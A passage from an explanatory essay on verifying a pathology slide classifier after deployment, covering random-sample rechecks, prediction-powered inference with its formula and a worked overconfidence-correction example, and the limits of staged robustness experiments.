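Even then, the profile is only a forecast, and the hospital should check it against the classifier's results in use. This is hard because many cases never receive a reliable label. If pathologists recheck only the slides that the classifier flags, they will not find the tumours it missed. They need to check a random sample of all slides.

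Checking slides is expensive, but the unchecked ones can help too. A method called prediction-powered inference combines a small labelled sample with a model's predictions on a much larger unlabelled one. For *n* labelled cases $(X_i, Y_i)$ and *N* unlabelled cases $\tilde X_j$, its estimate of the average of *Y* is

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(\tilde X_j)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i-f(X_i)\right)$$

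We can estimate a classifier's accuracy by correcting its average stated confidence with a small sample of checked cases. Suppose a classifier is 95% confident on average over 10,000 slides. Pathologists check another 200 slides chosen at random and find that it was right on 84% of them, with an average confidence of 94%. It was overconfident by 10 points on those slides, so its estimated accuracy is 95% − 10 points = 85%.

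The estimate is unbiased even if the confidence values are poor, as long as both samples are random. But after a shift, confidence can predict errors so poorly that the unlabelled slides add little or no precision. Vadlamani and colleagues address this by using the labelled cases to adjust the predictions to the new setting. They prove that, with enough data, the best weighting of the original and adjusted predictions gives an estimate at least as precise as one from the labelled sample alone.

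This provides a way to carry out the check, but it doesn't show that a good profile predicts good results in use. Wei and colleagues photographed printed pictures, and Pumacay and colleagues ran trials with a real robot arm. Both came closer to real use than simulations do, but they were staged experiments, not studies of systems that people relied on. Following one deployed classifier would show only whether the forecast for that classifier was right. To find out whether profiles predict results more generally, researchers would need to record them for many systems before release, then check whether systems with better scores fail less often and whether failures occur under the conditions with the lowest scores.
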